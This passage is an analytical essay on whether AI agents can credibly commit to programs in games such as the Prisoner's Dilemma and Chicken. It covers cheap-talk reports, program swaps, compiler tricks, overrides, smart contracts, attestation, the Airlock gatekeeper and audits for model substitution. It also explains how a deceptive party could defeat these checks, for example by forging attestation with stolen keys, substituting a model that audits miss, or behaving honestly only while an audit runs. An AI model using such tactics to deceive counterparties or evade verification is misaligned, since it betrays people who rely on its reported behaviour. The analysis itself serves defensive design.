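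A language model is also a less predictable executor than a computer running code. When Mirror meets itself, the rule allows both copies to share or both to take, a problem Rubinstein pointed out. Opus chose sharing, which Glass defends as what someone writing such a strategy probably intended. An owner therefore depends on the executor's judgement and would need to know which model is actually reading the program. In eight rounds, Fable 5's safety filter blocked a harmless document called "Chivalry", and another model had to take over. Outside an experiment, a failure like that could stop a punishment from being carried out.

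Programs can also come into conflict when they read each other correctly. "Cooperation coalition" punishes players who share with defectors, so it punishes the player who shares with everybody. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from that generous player. Both share with Mirror, but they take from each other, and neither owner can back down once the executor has the documents. Schelling warned about a similar collision of commitments.

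### What the experimenters guarantee

The argument for threats in code has four premises, and the researchers enforce most of them by running the games themselves. The table shows how each study treats each premise.

| Study | Is the program final once the other side reads it? | Does the displayed version run? | Does the output take effect automatically? | Does the text determine the behaviour? |
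|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | During a match, but authors rewrite it afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the moves so far and any random draws |
| *Policy-Conditioned Policies* | Only while the other player responds | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the program doesn't read the other's code |
| Todorov and colleagues | In the equilibrium test, but not during learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, the numbers and the formula do |
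| Glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the reading model also matters |

An experiment that guarantees programs will run tests how well models read and write them. It cannot show whether owners can bind themselves to their programs, because the researchers enforce that commitment. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case, because players don't need to be bound to carry out its punishment.

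Cooperation between language models doesn't have to come from a threat either. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the models read no programs and made no binding commitments. Without information about how similar the players were, eight of the nine models defected practically every time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them switched to full cooperation once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. Three cooperated at least some of the time even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. To show that a threat makes two copies of one model cooperate in a program game, researchers would have to remove the punishment branches and see whether cooperation falls.

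A direct test of binding would use Chicken and show each owner the programs' outputs before they take effect. Only half of the owners could then replace their own program's output. If threats deterred only when owners could not replace the output, the difference between the two groups would measure the value of being bound.

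## When the code that runs is not the code that was read

Strangers who meet online have no experimenter to run both programs and promise that nobody has tampered with them. Threats in code work only if owners commit to their programs in advance, the displayed text is the one that runs, every change in behaviour shows in that text, and the output takes effect without the owner's consent. Each condition can fail separately, and the table shows the effect of each failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Column has honestly submitted the matching program.

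| Failure | What Column's program reads | What Row does |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved report | The matching program's text, which Row has sent | Runs a program that always defects |
| Replacement | The matching program, which Row has really installed | Swaps it for a defecting program before the game |
| Same text, different behaviour | The matching program, which really runs | Arranges for something outside the text to turn "cooperate" into "defect" |
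| Override | The matching program, which really runs and returns "cooperate" | Ignores the output and defects |

In each case, Column's program finds a text identical to its own and cooperates, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. If Column expects this, Column does better by submitting a program that always defects, and both owners get 1. All four failures have the same payoffs, but a remedy for one may not prevent another.

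### A report that anyone could send

In their example code, Critch and colleagues write each program as a Python function and attach its source text as separate data. Opponents receive only the attached text. Critch and colleagues assume that this text matches the function, but Python doesn't check, so a programmer could write a function that always defects and attach the text of one that always cooperates.

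Suppose each owner reports a program in this way. Whether Row plans to cooperate or defect, its best report is the text of the matching program, because Column's program then cooperates. By defecting, Row gets 5 instead of the 1 it would get if Column's program defected too. Column's program receives the same text either way, so the report carries no information about which program Row runs. Economists call this *cheap talk*, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't bind the sender. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, mutual defection is then the only pure equilibrium outcome.

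Some owners may report honestly anyway. Suppose a share h of them submit the matching program and say so, while the rest claim to have submitted it and defect. An honest owner who submits the matching program gets 3 from the honest owners and 0 from the liars, an average of 3h. An honest owner who openly defects gets 1 from everybody. An honest owner therefore does at least as well by trusting reports if h is at least 1/3. But a liar gets 5h + (1 − h) = 1 + 4h, which is always more than 3h, so owners need some reason besides the payoffs to be honest.

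*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in machine learning. Some learning methods assume that each agent knows its opponent's parameters, the numbers that determine how the opponent behaves. An agent using these methods needs proof that the opponent really runs the parameters it reports. Owners who want to keep their parameters private may ask a mediator to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues point out that the mediator can sell false assurances without risk, because no single agent can provide evidence of the cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would pay up to 2 for such an assurance, the difference between 5 and 3.

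### A program that changes after inspection

A report can also be true when Row makes it and false an hour later. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list owners' ability to modify code after inspection among the difficulties for program equilibrium. Suppose Column's program reads Row's at noon and selects cooperation, and the executor runs Row's program at one o'clock. Row can swap programs in between. A second inspection at 12:55 would still leave Row five minutes to do so.

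Owners also have honest reasons to change a program, such as fixing a bug. A ban on changes prevents these repairs as well as betrayals, so Row may be stuck with a program it knows is faulty. Column can safely allow a new version only if Column's program reads that version before its own action becomes final.

### The right text with the wrong behaviour

Row's text has to equal Column's, so Row can't hide an extra instruction in it. But a *compiler* usually translates the text into instructions for the machine, and a compiler can make a harmless text do something else. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a master password to the program that checks users' logins. When somebody uses it to build a new compiler from a clean source text, the new compiler does the same. Nobody who reads the source text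 of the login program or the new compiler will find anything wrong.

The trick depends on a program that contains a copy of its own instructions, as Howard's matching program did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's compiler could turn "cooperate" into "defect" when compiling a genuine copy of the matching program.

A similar gap arises whenever a program's text refers to something it does not contain. Both matching programs might call a standard library function to compare two texts, and Row's machine might have its own version of that library. Or the program might be a single line that queries a certain AI model about whether to cooperate and follows its output. Column's program can compare that line with its own, but the behaviour depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training.

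*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a model's weights as incomprehensible to other agents, so access to them would help less than access to source code. Column could still check whether two sets of weights are identical, which is all the matching program does with texts. It would also need to compare the instructions each owner gives the model, since the same model may cooperate under one set and defect under another.

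### An owner with the last word

In Oesterheld's definition of the program game, each owner's payoff depends directly on what the two programs return, so neither owner can override their program's output. In practice, a program may only display "cooperate" on a screen, leaving its owner to carry out that action or override it.

If Row can change its program's output after both programs have run, Row again has the later decision that submitting a program was supposed to remove. Row gets 3 by letting the output stand and 5 by changing it, so Row changes it. If Column can do the same, the owners are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and the outputs are only cheap talk. Here an override undermines only the promise to cooperate, but in Chicken it also undermines the threat.

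Partial protection works less well against overrides than against disguised programs. A disguise that fails costs Row 2, which is why catching half of all disguised programs was enough. When an override fails, both programs have already run, so the output stands and Row still gets 3. If an attempt succeeds with probability v, it brings 3 + 2v on average, which is more than 3 even if v is only 1%. To deter Row, somebody has to impose a penalty for failed attempts of at least

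2v/(1 − v).

That is about 0.22 if one attempt in ten succeeds, and 2 if half do. The matching program can't impose this penalty because it has already acted.

### One computer for both programs

Tennenholtz deals with several of these problems by having the owners hand their programs to a shared computer. Column's program reads the file the computer is about to run, so it doesn't depend on a report from Row. If the computer accepts no changes after submission, Row can't replace the file either. The computer also supplies the compiler. Tennenholtz's proofs need only a few simple operations, such as comparing two files and choosing between two instructions, so the programming language can leave out clocks, outside files and AI models.

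The owners still have to trust whoever runs the computer. They also need the programs' outputs to take effect, and Tennenholtz acknowledges that a person, rather than the computer, may control whether that happens. In the disk-sharing example, a shared computer that controls the disks can open Row's disk as soon as Row's program returns "cooperate". If the disk is in Row's office, the computer can only report the program's output, and Row decides whether to open the disk.

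Strangers often have no computer that both trust. The other remedies try to provide some of what it would have given them.

### Published fingerprints

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a text of any length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. The widely used SHA-256 method has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, or about 10⁷⁷, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely.

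If Row publishes a fingerprint of its program on Monday, anyone who receives the program on Friday can check that the text is the same. This protects against replacement if somebody checks the file that actually runs.

Fingerprints also let two owners choose their programs simultaneously without a shared computer. Both publish their fingerprints first and their texts afterwards. Neither can adapt its program to the other's, because a revised text would not match its fingerprint. This is useful in Chicken, where an owner who committed first and visibly would submit a program that always drives on, and get a payoff of 4. The owners need a rule for anyone who publishes a fingerprint and then withholds the text. For example, the other program could treat this as a departure and punish it.

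But Row can publish the matching program with its correct fingerprint and run something else, so a fingerprint alone is still an unproved report of what is running. It doesn't prevent overrides either.

A fingerprint can also stand in for code that its owner wants to keep secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, describes an AI model that inspects secret code inside protected hardware and attaches its assessment to the code's fingerprint. Other people can then rely on the assessment without seeing the code, but the model can misread the code even when nobody wrote it to deceive the model.

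### Smart contracts

A *blockchain* is a record that many computers keep jointly under common rules. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) defines a *smart contract* as computer code with its own address on a blockchain. The computers all run the same published code and have to agree on the result, so Row can't secretly run something different. A player can use such a contract to commit to a plan that depends on what the others do, even in a game played only once.

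A smart contract can also prevent overrides if the action is a payment on the blockchain. The owners deposit the money beforehand, and the code pays it out without their further approval. For this reason, *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* describes the approach as particularly suitable for investment problems. It also shows that the approach can produce efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

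It is harder to bind an action that happens outside the contract, such as delivering a car. The contract could hold a deposit of 2 from Row and keep it if Row defects, which would cancel the gain from an override in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the code can't detect whether the car arrived, so it has to rely on somebody's report, which may be as unreliable as Row's own. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that a commitment can be perfectly credible while its inputs misrepresent the state of the world.

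They also question whether the network is a neutral executor. Whoever decides the order in which submissions enter the record may see other people's submissions and insert their own before or after them. In Chicken, this could turn a simultaneous game into one where a favoured owner commits first and gets 4. Publishing fingerprints before texts would help, because whoever decides the order would see nothing useful at the time.

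The network may not check everything people submit to it. Sun and colleagues distinguish commitments backed by a mathematical proof of correct execution from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023, proving that even a small language model had run correctly took 10 to 20 times as long as running it, so most systems relied on monitoring. Penalties work badly when cheating occasionally brings an enormous gain, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited this and caused a loss of $20 million.

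### The DAO

The best-known case of people overriding a smart contract came in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised about $150 million that spring, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of what the code did. In June, somebody used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, out of the fund. The ether was worth roughly $50 million at the time.

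The code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave the community time to debate what to do. Some people wanted to let the result stand, because the contract had done what its text allowed. In July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to another contract, from which the investors could withdraw it. A minority refused to switch and continued the old record, which became known as Ethereum Classic.

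The code that ran was the code everyone could read, and the community changed the outcome anyway. The executor, rather than an owner, overrode the contract, which shows that a smart contract binds people only as long as those who run the network go along with it.

The DAO held roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, and thousands of people had money in it. Hardly anyone would rewrite a shared record over an ordinary contract, so the case doesn't show that two owners could easily escape a crash in Chicken. But people supported the override because they saw the loss as an unfair result of a programming mistake, and a damaging punishment can look much the same, especially if the program has misread a harmless text. An executor willing to undo mistakes may therefore be tempted to undo punishments too.

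### Hardware that vouches for its program

Protected hardware can provide evidence about which program is running. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer chip that keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's operator. *Remote attestation* is a proof that the expected program is running there, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as useful because the person checking can't inspect the machine directly. It works roughly as follows:

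1. The chip loads Row's program and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
3. Column's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read.

This links the text to what the machine runs, which a published fingerprint does not do. If the proof holds, Row cannot misreport its program or replace it unnoticed.

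But the fingerprint is useful to Column only if Column knows which code it identifies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that an owner who keeps their code secret can prove that some program ran correctly, but can't convince anyone by attestation alone that the program is trustworthy. The chip also usually takes the fingerprint of the compiled program, so Column needs a compiler it trusts to reproduce the fingerprint from the source code. Attestation also doesn't show what Row will do with the output.

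The protection slows a model only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model on one graphics chip with and without it. The protection reduced the text produced per second by about 3% when the model handled 64 requests at a time, and by 15% when it handled one. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, because a provider has to choose to offer attestation.

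### A gatekeeper that both sides can check

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes combining attestation with control over actions. An AI agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through it. Before signing a contract, both parties use attestation to check which version of the Airlock is running. The agent must then supply, for each action, a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof fails.

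In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most €2,000, in hotels rated at least 7. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the agency's agent proves that the trip is complete, so the family can't withhold the payment at that point.

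This approach avoids the problem of hidden behaviour instead of solving it. The Airlock doesn't read the agent's code or predict what it will do, so a strange compiler or unfamiliar weights make no difference. It also blocks overrides for everything it controls. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, the small program that checks proofs, and the descriptions of each tool's effects. A payment tool that charged more than its description allowed could exceed the budget despite a valid proof.

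Ciliberto and colleagues work out the design for one agent under one contract. If it were applied to both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract to cooperate would give each 3. Column would need no special protection if Row refused to sign, because Column would then be free to defect. Chicken is harder because if Row refuses to sign and drives on, a free Column does best to yield, which gives Row 4. To prevent this, before Row decides whether to sign, Column would have to bind itself to drive on against anyone who refuses.

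### When the trusted hardware fails

Attestation moves trust from Row to the maker of the chip, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this trust should have limits. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected areas on both Intel and AMD chips. According to SC Media, an information security news site, these included attestation keys. Someone with such a key could sign a statement that the matching program is running when it isn't.

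Neither company planned a fix. AMD's reason, given in its security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), is that the protection does not cover physical attacks. That limit may be reasonable for a company that rents computers in a guarded data centre, but it is a poor one for a program game in which Row keeps the machine at home, because Row then has both physical access and a reason to cheat. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, since the parties check what runs and not who runs it. Given these attacks, it matters who has access to the machine, and a neutral host would be safer than either owner.

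Other flaws are in the software of the protected area, and manufacturers can repair those. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes a five-month review in 2025 in which Intel and Google examined the code of Intel's latest version. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel then fixed. The trade publication CRN quotes Google's researchers as saying that the worst would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees". Before the fixes, an owner who used the software was relying on a guarantee that a dishonest operator could have broken.

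Attestation also relies on cryptography, because Column accepts the chip's statement only because it is digitally signed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, named no algorithm and did not mention attestation, so it is unclear whether any chip's signatures are at risk. If they are, someone might be able to forge a chip's statement without touching the chip.

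The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because those rest on different mathematics. A manufacturer that signs its attestations with those methods would avoid this danger, but its keys could still be stolen. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

### Which model is answering?

If a program asks an AI model what to do, Column needs to know which model is answering. Most people reach such models through a company's servers and see only the text that comes back. The company may save money by using a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and an owner who wants to defect could likewise substitute a less cooperative one.

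Model substitution does seem to happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers that claim to provide well-known models. They compared patterns in the answers with those of the official models, and 11 of the 24 services tested failed this comparison. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues chose popular resellers with undocumented sources, so the failure rate is little evidence about official providers. They also caution that a matching pattern doesn't prove which model is running, and that a service that passes once may change models later.

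Column can't verify which model a provider is using by running the advertised model itself and comparing answers word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions, using settings that should have removed all randomness, but the answers from different services never exactly matched those from their own copy. Statistical comparisons allow for such differences, and a dishonest provider can exploit that. When a provider replaced only 20% of the answers with those of a compressed version of the model, a standard test did no better than chance at detecting it.

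A newer test, *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026), does better. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for differences that affect all of a provider's answers, such as a setting that makes the model more random, and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. The company tried it on two models with public weights. The table shows how often it detected a provider that substituted another model for 10% of its answers.

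| Advertised model | Substitute | Type of request | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Short, fixed settings | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | Ordinary use | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary use | 100% | 100% |
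| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short, fixed settings | 89% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of cheats in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and type of request. Two older tests detected none when the company adjusted them to allow for the same range of honest settings. The new test wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models. A dishonest owner would also look for a substitute like the one in the 0% row.

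An audit of this kind deters a provider only if failing it carries a penalty. Suppose Row plays 200 separate games against opponents who cooperate, and uses a defecting model in 20 of them. Row gains 2 each time, or 40 in total. To deter Row, the penalty has to be at least about 58 if the audit catches this with probability 0.69, and about 121 if the probability is 0.33. The penalty might be a fine or the loss of future customers. If it is the loss of future customers, the threat again depends on later dealings, as it does in a repeated game.

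A single game is harder to protect, because Row needs only one false answer. One false answer in 200 is a substitution rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the lowest rate the company tested. Row may also recognise an audit and use the right model until it is over. Column would need evidence about the particular answer that decides the game. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, distinguishes proof that certain code is running from proof that a certain model produced a certain output, and mentions a method called SVIP for the latter. Even with proof of the output, Row could ignore the answer unless something other than Row carries it out.
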